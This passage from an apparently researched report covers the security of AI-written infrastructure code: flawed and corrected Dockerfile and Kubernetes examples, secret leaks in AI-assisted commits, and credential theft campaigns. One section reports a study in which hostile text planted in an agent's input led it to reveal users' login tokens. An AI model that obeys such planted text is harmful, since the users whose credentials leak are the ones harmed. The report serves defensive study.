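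WizardCoder-33B, an open model, wrote valid Terraform in 78% of attempts, but none of its files passed Checkov at the level with detailed rules. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* that models available in 2025 wrote more correct syntax and followed the user's intent more closely than earlier ones.

Konala and colleagues gave the most detailed instructions, providing their 16 models with Ansible's recommended practices and the relevant rules from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), whose benchmarks many companies use for compliance. Four of the models then produced compliant code, while the other 12 couldn't follow so many requirements at once. The best model met 95% to 100% of the CIS rules, compared with 23% to 43% for the human-written packages. This shows that a capable model can apply a long list of security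 rules if someone supplies it. It doesn't show that the model is a better engineer, because it had the rules in its prompt and the human authors were writing for general use.

### Scanner feedback and fine-tuning

A developer can give the model the scanner's report and ask for a corrected file instead of listing every rule in advance. Vargas and colleagues tried this once for each file with findings. The share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its Checkov rate only reached 2.8%. Trivy's findings usually concern one setting in one resource, which a model can change directly, whereas Checkov's often require adding resources, such as a new encryption key or log store. Correction can also break a file. WizardCoder's Trivy rate rose from 0.5% to 42.1%, but only 171 of its corrected files were valid Terraform, down from 397.

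Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, could make such feedback unnecessary. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on 22,000 examples they built from Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts with known weaknesses. They measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops if a model misses weaknesses or raises false alarms. CodeLlama's score rose from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspecting existing scripts, and from 0.276 to 0.771 for weaknesses in scripts it was writing itself, compared with GPT-4's 0.549 on the latter task.

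These figures measure whether the model points out a weakness, not whether it avoids one. In one example, the fine-tuned model writes a comment warning about a hard-coded password and then writes the password itself on the next line. Li and colleagues chose this approach because a model often lacks the information to fix such a problem alone, such as where the organization keeps its passwords. A warning helps a developer who reads the file, but an agent that deploys the file without human review would deploy the password too. The training covers only nine types of weakness, and it transferred poorly to Ansible when the researchers left Ansible out of the examples.

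Developers now use newer models than any tested in these experiments with generated templates. CodeLlama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also have successors. The newer agents that Wu and colleagues tested on application code responded well to a single sentence about security, and newer models may do the same when generating templates.

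### Infrastructure changes in real projects

In practice, an agent usually changes existing files in a project with its own conventions, and a developer may correct the result before anyone else sees it. Barrak and colleagues studied such changes in 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 public GitHub repositories. They searched the pull requests and their commits for signs of AI, such as an agent's account or a line naming the agent as co-author. In the table below, a disclosed agent is identifiable from the pull request itself, while a silent agent left traces only in the commits, usually under a developer's name.

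| Author | Share of pull requests | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (no trace of an agent) | 57.1% | 78.9% | – |
| Automation bots | 31.8% | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Silent agents | 8.0% | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 3.1% | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Agents' share of pull requests grew quickly. They accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 of about 35,400 in May 2026. Silent agents had the highest merge rate overall, mainly because developers used them in repositories that accept most changes from anyone. Within the same repository, maintainers merged silent agents' changes slightly less often than people's, after adjusting for size, tool and month. Bots had the lowest merge rate because they mostly propose version updates, which become obsolete when the next version appears. None of these rates measures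 security or how closely maintainers review changes, since maintainers can merge an insecure template as easily as a secure one.

Barrak and colleagues also compared the content of the changes. They paired each Terraform pull request by an agent with one by a person from the same repository, at most 90 days apart, and examined the 2,645 pairs in which both changed Amazon cloud configurations. They checked whether each change introduced a "sustainability smell", a setting that may waste computing resources or make the infrastructure harder to maintain. In these pairs, 10.4% of agents' pull requests and 10.3% of people's introduced at least one. Given the statistical uncertainty, agents' odds of introducing one could be anywhere from about 17% lower to 25% higher than people's, but the gap could not be close to Shaw's.

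This result doesn't contradict Shaw's, because the two studies measured different things. The six smells are oversized machines, a fixed number of machines without automatic scaling, disks without lifecycle rules, very long log retention, too many resources in one file, and Terraform state kept locally instead of in shared storage. None of them covers public buckets, open ports, missing encryption or excessive access rights. Local state, which made up about 70% of the smells, has some bearing on security because the state file can contain passwords. The two measures can also conflict on logs, since a security scanner flags a bucket without access logs and the sustainability check flags logs kept for too long.

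The equal rates may also partly reflect the method. An agent working in an existing repository sees the files already there, and Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot tended to repeat the safe or unsafe practices in the code around it. The smells clustered by repository, with both pull requests in a pair introducing one 3.4 times as often as chance would predict. Some of the changes counted as human probably also came from agents that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

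Barrak and colleagues also estimated a measure closer to security, the share of pull requests that broadened someone's access rights. They used labels from an AI model and corrected them with a human audit. The share was 14.2% for silent agents, 9.8% for people and 9.5% for disclosed agents, but the audit was too small to establish that silent agents differ from people. A new feature may also need broader rights, as with the tool library's permission to store photos. Comparing security directly would require running security scanners on both sides of the 2,645 pairs, before and after each change. Other researchers could do this because Barrak and colleagues have published their data.

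## Dockerfiles and Kubernetes manifests written by AI

Scanner counts show little about what an attacker could do with a flaw. In container files, the consequences range from almost nothing to control of every machine in the system. The tool library's flawed Dockerfile and Kubernetes manifest below illustrate this range. Both files are invented and contain more mistakes than a current model would usually make at once, but all of the mistakes are familiar.

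### A Dockerfile for the tool library

A developer asks for a Dockerfile for a Python web service that needs one package from a private package registry, and the model writes this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:latest
WORKDIR /app
ARG PACKAGE_TOKEN
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt \
    --index-url "https://build:${PACKAGE_TOKEN}@packages.example.org/simple"
RUN rm -f .env
EXPOSE 8000
CMD ["gunicorn", "--bind", "0.0.0.0:8000", "service:app"]
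```

The image builds and the website works, but the security problems start in the first line. The publisher can point the tag "latest" to a different image, just as the version tag of an action can be pointed to different code, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's account could get malicious code into the next build. A base image with no malicious code also brings risks. SecureWorld's *The DockSec Series, Part 1* points out that one line naming a Python image pulls in an entire operating system, with hundreds of packages and whatever known vulnerabilities they had on the day of publication.

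A model can't identify the current version of a base image from its training data. In an example from Docker, a GPT-4 assistant that could call a function to recommend a tag wrote a Dockerfile that specified `node:22-slim`. Someone still has to update the specified version to receive security fixes. *Refactoring for Dockerfile Quality* (2025) describes a build that failed because developers had chosen an old Debian release with outdated package repositories.

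The `ARG` line lets the developer pass the registry token to the build. Docker records the token in the image's build history, next to the command that used it. Anyone who can download the image can read the token there and use it to download the library's private packages, or to replace them if the token also allows publishing.

`COPY . .` copies the whole project folder into the image. This may include the Git history, test data and the `.env` file with the database password. An attacker who gets the image then has the password without breaking into the service.

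The file also lacks a `USER` line, so the service runs as root. If the package for resizing photos has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands inside the container, the attacker would run them as root and could rewrite the service's code to record members' passwords. They would also have a better chance of escaping from the container by exploiting a flaw in the operating system.

### Why a deleted secret stays in the image

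The line `RUN rm -f .env` does not remove `.env` from the image, because the `COPY` step has already stored the file in an earlier layer. Each layer is an archive of the files that one step added or changed, and the deletion only adds another layer with a marker that hides the file.

A file deleted in a later build step remains in the image. It isn't visible in a running container, which combines all the layers, but anyone who downloads the image receives every layer and can extract the file from the earlier one. Deleting a file removes it from the image only if this happens in the step that created it, for example when one `RUN` command downloads an archive, unpacks it and deletes it.

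It is safer to keep the secret out of every layer from the start:

```dockerfile
# syntax=docker/dockerfile:1
FROM python:3.14-slim@sha256:<digest>
WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=pip_conf,target=/etc/pip.conf \
    pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt
COPY service/ ./service/
USER 10001
EXPOSE 8000
CMD ["gunicorn", "--bind", "0.0.0.0:8000", "service:app"]
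```

The placeholder `<digest>` stands for a fingerprint that identifies one exact image. The developer gives the build command a settings file that contains the registry token. The installation step can read this file, but Docker doesn't store it in a layer. The other changes copy only the files that the service needs and run the service under an account without special rights. If the team has already published the old image, it also has to rotate the token and the database password, just as it would if they had leaked in a commit.

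### Ignore files that fall behind

Many projects keep `COPY . .` and rely on a `.dockerignore` file, which lists the files Docker should leave out. The list may be correct when a model writes it but become incomplete later. If the tool library's ignore file excludes `.env`, and an agent adds a second settings file called `.env.production` six months later, the next build copies the new file into the image. Xie (2026) calls this configuration drift in *VibeGuard* and argues that AI assistants create ignore files on request but don't return to them when new kinds of files appear.

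Nothing fails when this happens, so the leak can go unnoticed. Other kinds of drift are easier to spot. *Taming the Drift* (2026) gives the example of a `COPY` instruction that still refers to a folder under its old name. Scanners that read only the Dockerfile will miss this too, but the next build fails and somebody has to fix it. An ignore file can produce similar errors if it excludes everything by default and then lists the exceptions:

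```text
*
!requirements.txt
!service
```

A new settings file in the main folder now stays out of the image automatically. If a developer forgets to list a new folder that the service needs, the build or the service breaks, but the mistake doesn't expose anything.

### The Claude Code leak

Xie's main example of a packaging failure is a leak at Anthropic. On March 31, 2026, the company published version 2.1.88 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to its original code. This one contained all of that code, nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

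Anthropic told VentureBeat that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". ITPro reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated". An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this.

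Xie attributes the leak more specifically to the project being set to produce source maps and to a missing or incomplete `.npmignore` file, npm's equivalent of `.dockerignore`. This would explain the leak, but the company's statements don't confirm it. Xie also blames a known bug in Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript. The title of the bug report Xie cites refers to Bun's development server, so the bug's connection to a published package is doubtful.

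There is no good evidence that AI wrote the faulty configuration. Xie treats the leak as a failure of AI-written software because the tool's development lead had said that "100% of my contributions to Claude Code were written by Claude Code", but this doesn't establish who wrote the packaging rules. Anthropic's explanations suggest that a person made a mistake in a manual step. BeyondMachines mentions reports of a similar exposure in February 2025, which, if accurate, would suggest a longstanding weakness in the release process. The case is still relevant to AI-written code because an agent that writes build files can easily leave out the same exclusion, and tests of the program won't reveal the omission.

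Xie's proposed tool, VibeGuard, checks a project just before publication for source maps, incomplete ignore files, secrets, risky dependencies and other files that don't belong in a package. The timing matters because builds normally generate source maps, which a check of each commit could miss. Xie tested the tool on eight small invented projects, including a replica of the Claude Code leak and one in which a Dockerfile copied too much. VibeGuard found every planted type of flaw, raised two false alarms and blocked all seven flawed projects.

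Xie planted the flaws that the tool looks for, so this result shows that the tool works as designed but is little evidence of how many leaks it would catch in real projects. A team can apply the same idea without the tool by listing the contents of each finished package or image before publishing it. For npm packages, `npm pack --dry-run` produces the list.

### A Kubernetes manifest for the same service

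The Dockerfile determines what is in the image, and the manifest determines what the running container may do. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, usually with one container each, on a group of machines called a cluster. This manifest would start the tool library's service:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: tool-library
spec:
  replicas: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: tool-library}
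  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: tool-library}
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: web
          image: registry.example.org/tool-library:latest
          ports:
            - containerPort: 8000
          env:
            - name: DATABASE_PASSWORD
              value: "drill-and-ladder"
          securityContext:
            privileged: true
          volumeMounts:
            - name: uploads
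              mountPath: /uploads
      volumes:
        - name: uploads
          hostPath:
            path: /var/lib
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRoleBinding
metadata:
  name: tool-library
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: cluster-admin
subjects:
  - kind: ServiceAccount
    name: default
    namespace: default
```

The lines before the image line only name the service and set the number of copies to two. The table covers the rest of the file in order, followed by two things the file omits. Unless otherwise noted, the assumption is that the attacker can already run commands in the container through the flaw in the photo package.

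| Setting | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Image tagged `latest` | With a stolen publishing token, a way to replace the image that Kubernetes starts next |
| Password in plain text | Access to the member database for anyone who can read the manifest and reach the database |
| `privileged: true` | Nearly all the powers of the host machine's administrator, and with them every container on that machine |
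| Host folder `/var/lib` | Files that Kubernetes stores there for other pods, including their secrets |
| `cluster-admin` rights | Control of the whole cluster, including every secret stored in it |
| No resource limits | Computing power for their own programs, and a way to slow down or crash other services |
| No network policy | Connections to every other pod, and a way to send stolen data out |

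A model that edits the file until the errors stop could easily end up with the more dangerous lines, since privileged mode removes most permission errors and `/var/lib` exists on nearly every Linux machine.

The last block of the file gives administrator rights to the default service account, the identity that pods use unless assigned another. Every other pod in the same part of the cluster that uses this account also gets those rights. Much narrower rights can also be dangerous. McCune (2026), in *The state of DevSecOps, more AI Risks, and Kubernetes vulnerabilities*, points to a case in which apparently read-only access to a cluster was enough to run commands.

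The corrected manifest removes these rights and adds the missing limits:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: tool-library
spec:
  replicas: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: tool-library}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: tool-library}
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 10001
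        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
        - name: web
          image: registry.example.org/tool-library@sha256:<digest>
          ports:
            - containerPort: 8000
          env:
            - name: DATABASE_PASSWORD
              valueFrom:
                secretKeyRef: {name: tool-library-db, key: password}
          securityContext:
            allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
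            readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
            capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
          resources:
            requests: {cpu: 100m, memory: 256Mi}
            limits: {cpu: 500m, memory: 512Mi}
          volumeMounts:
            - {name: uploads, mountPath: /uploads}
            - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
      volumes:
        - name: uploads
          emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 500Mi}
        - name: tmp
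          emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 200Mi}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: tool-library
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: tool-library}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
    - from:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: ingress-nginx}
      ports:
        - {port: 8000}
  egress:
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
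            matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      ports:
        - {port: 53, protocol: UDP}
        - {port: 53, protocol: TCP}
    - to:
        - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.0/24}
      ports:
        - {port: 5432}
        - {port: 443}
```

Linux divides the administrator's powers into parts called capabilities, and this container runs with none of them. It can write only to two temporary folders. The network policy lets the website's entry point connect to the service and the service reach only the cluster's DNS, the database and the photo storage. The addresses are examples. The policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces it.

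Applying the new file with the usual command, `kubectl apply`, does not delete the old administrator rights, even though they no longer appear in the file. Somebody has to remove them separately.

### Tests of generated Dockerfiles and build scripts

Flood's test of AI-written Dockerfiles is the most direct, and its detectors flagged nearly all of them. The flagged files are all in one category, container security, so the result doesn't distinguish a missing `USER` line from a copied password. Flood recommends that teams write Dockerfiles by hand or start from approved templates. Templates are a sensible precaution, but the test included no handwritten files, so it doesn't show that writing Dockerfiles by hand is safer.

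*Refactoring for Dockerfile Quality* compares models with developers on whether their revised Dockerfiles still build. A missing base image caused 16 of the 108 build failures among the developers' versions and 4 of the 74 among the models'. The developers had often used private images that weren't on Docker Hub, while the models had mostly named images that didn't exist.

Evidence from real projects is more reassuring, but it concerns build scripts, which compile programs and fetch their dependencies, rather than Dockerfiles or Kubernetes manifests. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 945 Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make files that coding agents had changed in 387 pull requests on GitHub. It used a scanner called Sniffer to check each file before and after the change for "smells", or signs of poor quality or security.

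| Result of the agent's change | Files |
|---|---|
| No smells before or after | 824 |
| New smells | 66 |
| Fewer smells | 31 |
| Existing smells unchanged | 24 |

Agents thus introduced smells in 7% of the files. Most of the 364 new smells affected maintenance more than security. The most common, with 97 cases, was a dependency without a fixed version, which carries much the same risk as a base image tagged `latest`. Sniffer also detected five new hard-coded credentials. In one of the improved files, GitHub Copilot moved existing credentials out of the build script.

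Many files were clean partly because the work was easy. Ghammam and Almukhtar inspected 100 of the clean files by hand and found that most of the changes were simple, such as a new version number. Developers merged 61.4% of the pull requests, usually without editing them. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer smells.

### Manifests at three levels of request

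Rory McCune, who also edited the newsletter cited above, built a tool called Dearbhadh to assess how well AI models handle Kubernetes security. Its *Manifest Test Assessment* (2026) is a small but informative test of 16 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had to write a manifest for the web server nginx in response to three requests. One didn't mention security, another asked for a configuration suitable for production, and the last asked for a "properly secured and hardened" one.

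McCune's tool deployed each manifest to a test cluster and rated its security from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the manifest met the strictest of Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards, and a 1 meant it had no security settings.

| Request | Manifests that ran | Average security score | Ran and scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 of 16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Production | 8 of 16 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Hardened | 13 of 16 | 4.7 | 10 |

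The models could evidently produce the security settings but seldom included them unless the request called for them. Their basic manifests were still much safer than the flawed manifest from the tool library. The assessment placed 13 of them in the standards' Baseline category, which rules out privileged containers, so a low score mostly reflected missing protections.

At the production level, half of the manifests failed, often because of the added protections. The standard nginx image starts as root and assigns its cache folders to a less privileged user, which requires the CHOWN capability. Four models removed that capability but kept nginx running as root, so it crashed. Three others switched to a non-root user without making the necessary changes, and one used setting names that don't exist. Gemma 4 31B, a small model, succeeded at this level with a manifest that had no security settings.

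These crashes are also a security concern because a developer who sees one may ask the model to make the service run, and the quickest way is to remove the protections. At the hardened level, Gemini 3 Flash found a better solution, an nginx image designed to run without root. Gemma recommended the same image in a comment but didn't use it, and its hardened manifest crashed.

The results for individual models are not very reliable, because each model had only one attempt per request. According to Dearbhadh's *Methodology*, Claude Code did the scoring under human guidance, although several Claude models were among those tested. The scoring was also inconsistent. One model lost marks for a network capability that the strictest standard allows, while two others with the same setting got full marks. Checking whether a manifest ran is more objective, but that test covered only a single web server.

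An earlier study, *Prompt-Driven and Kubernetes Error Report-Aware Container Orchestration* (2025), used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, to write manifests for nginx and four databases. Of 30 cases, 20 succeeded immediately, and the models repaired 8 of the other 10 after receiving Kubernetes' error messages. But the automated check was a dry run, in which Kubernetes examines the file without starting anything. McCune's tool started the containers, and most of the production manifests that failed in that test would probably have passed a dry run.

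The first drafts in the 2025 study often lacked security settings, which the researchers attribute to how rarely online tutorials include them. Kubernetes accepts a manifest without these settings, so no error message reveals that they are missing. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) warns that automatic repairs can also be too restrictive, satisfying the security rules but breaking a connection another service needs.

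Some research doesn't measure security. *Intent-Based Kubernetes Configuration via LLMs* (Sacco, Zilli and Marchetto, 2025) trained three small models to write manifests and scored them by their similarity to reference answers. One reference answer, for a Redis database, has no security settings and no image version, so a model that added either could score lower.

### Manifests written by people

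People leave out the same protections when they write manifests. *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* (Rahman et al., 2023) found 1,051 security misconfigurations in 2,039 manifests from 92 open-source projects. Its 11 categories of misconfiguration include missing resource limits and missing security settings, both of which were also common in the models' basic manifests.

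*Does Generative AI Generate Smells Related to Container Orchestration?* is the closest AI counterpart to Rahman's study. It examined 98 manifests written by ChatGPT and found at least one smell in about 36% of them, most often unset CPU and memory requirements. This can't settle whether people or ChatGPT write safer manifests, because the two studies looked for different sets of problems and their rates are hard to compare. Rahman's figures work out to about one misconfiguration for every two manifests, but several may come from the same file, so the share of affected manifests could be well below half.

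Not every finding needs to be fixed, either. Rahman and colleagues reported ten of the misconfigurations to the projects' developers, who agreed to fix six.

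## Secrets exposed in AI-assisted commits and configuration

Passwords and keys end up in commits (saved changes to a repository) as well as in image layers, and anyone can search public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits from 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming figures, but it also published monthly data in which the gap between the two rates had disappeared by December 2025.

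### How GitGuardian counted secrets

GitGuardian scans public commits for text that looks like a credential. Each of its specific detectors recognizes one provider's key format, for example by a fixed prefix. Together, these detectors produced 55% of the findings in 2025. Its generic detectors look for random-looking text where the context suggests a credential, and they raise more false alarms. For detectors prone to false alarms, GitGuardian counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence to be valid. A machine-learning filter then removes text that is probably harmless, including some dummy passwords.

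The totals depend heavily on this filtering. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the previous edition's figure of 23.8 million secrets for 2024. GitGuardian has since improved the filter and reprocessed its older data, and the 2024 total is now about 21 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

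Most of the growth in leaked secrets in 2025 came from the volume of new code. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, faster than the number of secrets, so the leak rate fell slightly, from 1.57 secrets per 100 commits in 2024 to about 1.48. AI may well have increased the total by helping people write more code, but it did not raise the average number of secrets leaked per public commit.

GitGuardian identified Claude Code commits by searching for a "Co-Authored-By" line with an Anthropic email address. It found 22 such commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Over the year they made up 0.4% of the commits and 0.9% of the leaks. If a developer removed the line, the commit went into the comparison group. The line also doesn't show who added the secret, since a developer can paste a key into a file and then have the agent commit it.

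| Period in 2025 | Claude Code-assisted commits | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 3.2% | 1.5% (all public commits) |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | about 13 (human commits) |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | about 13 (human commits) |

These figures are not fully consistent, because the 3.2% rate for the year is higher than the 3.1% rate for the worst month. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a credential, but dividing all the secrets by all the commits gives the same number, so it is probably the number of secrets per 100 commits. If so, a commit with ten keys counts ten times, and a few commits with many secrets could account for much of the difference. The exact rates are uncertain, but both measures show Claude Code-assisted commits leaking about twice as much for at least part of 2025.

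### Possible reasons for the gap

Commit size could explain much of the higher leak rate in AI-assisted commits. From April onward, assisted commits had about twice as many lines on average as other commits, so a doubled leak rate per commit would mean roughly the same rate per line. GitGuardian found that both commit sizes and leak rates had evened out by the end of the year, though it also writes that assisted commits "remain consistently larger". It didn't publish rates per line or compare commits of equal size. Shaw's results for cloud templates changed considerably after a similar adjustment for size.

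People may also have used Claude Code for riskier work. A new project needs its database password and service keys at the start, so its early commits probably leak more than later maintenance does. New projects also tend to use new services, and eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret in 2025 belonged to AI services. GitHub's push protection rejects commits that contain keys in a known format, but it takes time to cover new providers. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 leaked keys it found for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 as an example of this delay.

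Inexperience is another plausible cause. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. A beginner may not know that a password deleted from a file stays in the repository's history. However, GitGuardian doesn't report leak rates by developer experience or project age, so neither explanation has been tested.

GitGuardian connects the later decline to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The rate had already started to fall after August, so the new model can't be the whole reason. Assisted commits were also increasing very quickly, and most of the people who made them in December had not made any in spring. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to commit. Given the December figures, the 2025 average is weak evidence about the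 agents developers use now.

### Placeholders and memorized keys

An AI model can contribute to a leak without ever handling a real secret. Suppose the tool library starts using an outside service that detects damage in photos of returned tools. The model writes this line:

```python
client = DamageClient(api_key="YOUR_API_KEY")
```

The placeholder is harmless, and scanners rightly ignore it. But the program won't work until somebody supplies a real key, and the obvious place to put it is between those quotation marks. If the developer does this by hand in a later commit, GitGuardian's method attributes the leak to a person. A better line leaves no place for the key in the file:

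```python
client = DamageClient(api_key=os.environ["DAMAGE_API_KEY"])
```

The program now reads the key from an environment variable, which the operating system passes to it at startup. Pearce and colleagues' tests of Copilot suggest that a project that already loads its credentials this way will get more code that does the same.

A model may also reproduce a real key that it memorized during training. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated this with language models. Public code contains millions of keys that a code model could memorize. The key would usually belong to a stranger and already be public, but the model could expose it to people who would never have searched for it. GitGuardian doesn't count memorized keys separately, so its data can't be used to measure how often current models reproduce them.

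### Local credentials in prompts, logs and agent skills

Coding agents usually access services through credentials the developer has already set up. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the typical cases: an SSH key for remote logins, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and an npm token in a settings file. Anyone who copies one of these can use it from any other machine.

An agent can spread secrets through its normal work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent collects source files, configuration, error messages and the output of tests and commands in its context, the text that the model reads before each step. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. If the photo upload fails at the tool library, an agent might print the service's settings to find the cause. The database password is then in the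 conversation, and the agent may copy it into a test script and commit the script. Kenney and colleagues describe how a key that a user pastes into a chat can also end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error reports. Deleting the original message doesn't remove those copies.

Developers' machines hold many secrets that could be exposed by accident. In November 2025, attackers used compromised npm packages to steal secrets in a campaign called Shai-Hulud 2. GitGuardian examined the stolen data and found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each of these appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and tool caches. Most of the machines (59%) were pipeline runners rather than personal computers.

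The best data on credentials that leak while an agent is running concerns agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake credentials, both normally and with hostile text planted in the material it had to process. Three of the researchers then reviewed every skill that had behaved suspiciously.

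The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked because the developer was careless, and the other 83 were malicious. Debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the problems in the careless skills. Agents pass printed output to the model, so a line that prints a login token puts it in the conversation, rather than only on the screen as it would on a developer's own computer. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's login tokens, and the researchers confirmed that hostile text could get the agent to reveal them.

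Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable, but they include any skill that exposed a credential while running, even if the credential was visible only to the model and the user. In 237 of the 437 careless skills, the leak appeared mainly or only when the researchers supplied hostile text. The risk is therefore much greater for an agent that reads web pages or strangers' bug reports than for one that works only on the team's own files.

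In 107 skills, developers had published their own credentials in the code or documentation. For 72% of these cases, the researchers found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages, such as references to Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. They suggest that AI tools are spreading the practice. The figure doesn't establish this, because they give no comparable share for skills without leaks, and most people who write skills for AI agents presumably use AI themselves. A commit message may also mention Claude simply because the skill is for Claude.

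Ordinary secret scanners would miss most of the affected skills. In 76.3% of them, the leak arose from the written instructions and the code together, so a tool that examines only one of the two can't detect it.

### Keys in MCP configuration files

Developers connect agents to databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server carries out the agent's requests, and a configuration file tells the agent how to start it. The tool library's file might look like this:

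```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "loans": {
      "command": "postgres-mcp",
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI": "postgresql://library:drill-and-ladder@db.example.org/loans"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The address in the last setting includes the database password. Teams often want to share this file so that everyone's agent has the same tools, and the easiest way is to commit it. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them, and some of the others may have worked too, since it can't test every kind of key. Google keys made up 19% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL database addresses 14%.

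This is a tiny part of the 28.65 million, but the cause is unusually clear. GitGuardian points out that the setup guides for popular MCP servers include instructions to put the key in the configuration file or in the command that starts the server. A developer who follows these instructions therefore creates a file that is unsafe to commit. An AI model that was trained on those guides, or looks them up, will probably write the same file.

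Developers often have little choice about handling secrets because the services they use require them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. Fifty-three percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access that can expire.

### What attackers do with stolen credentials

An exposed secret is useful to an attacker only while it works, but many keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% were still valid, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. Replacing a key takes effort because copies may be in pipelines, images and other teams' projects, and missing one can break a service. Warnings often have little effect. When GitGuardian and Google traced leaked private keys to website certificates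 and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, fewer than 10% replied.

*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November 2026 theft campaign that the security company Aikido discovered and named wfx-loot. The attacker already had GitHub tokens belonging to thousands of developers and used them to run a secret-stealing script in other people's pipelines. The campaign did not result from AI-written code, but it shows how much access one stolen credential can give.

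From November 10, the attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The pull requests showed whether a token could write to the repository. If it could, the attacker added a script to a workflow or to another step that runs automatically, then undid the change within a minute and deleted the run and its logs. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of workflow runs. The script ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent the attacker pipeline secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools.

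About 10,400 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account could write to but didn't own. A volunteer's token from an unrelated hobby project could therefore expose the tool library's pipeline if nobody had revoked the volunteer's write access.

Zorz doesn't explain how the attacker first obtained the tokens. After an earlier campaign called Megalodon, the security company Hudson Rock found that 331 of 978 affected usernames matched computers infected with infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords, according to The Hacker News (2026). Attackers can also use stolen tokens to find secrets in old code. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes an October campaign that took cloud and AI credentials from source files, Git history and pipelines. Such a campaign could take a key that an agent committed and somebody later deleted.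 The accounts hit in that campaign were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot, although Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible.

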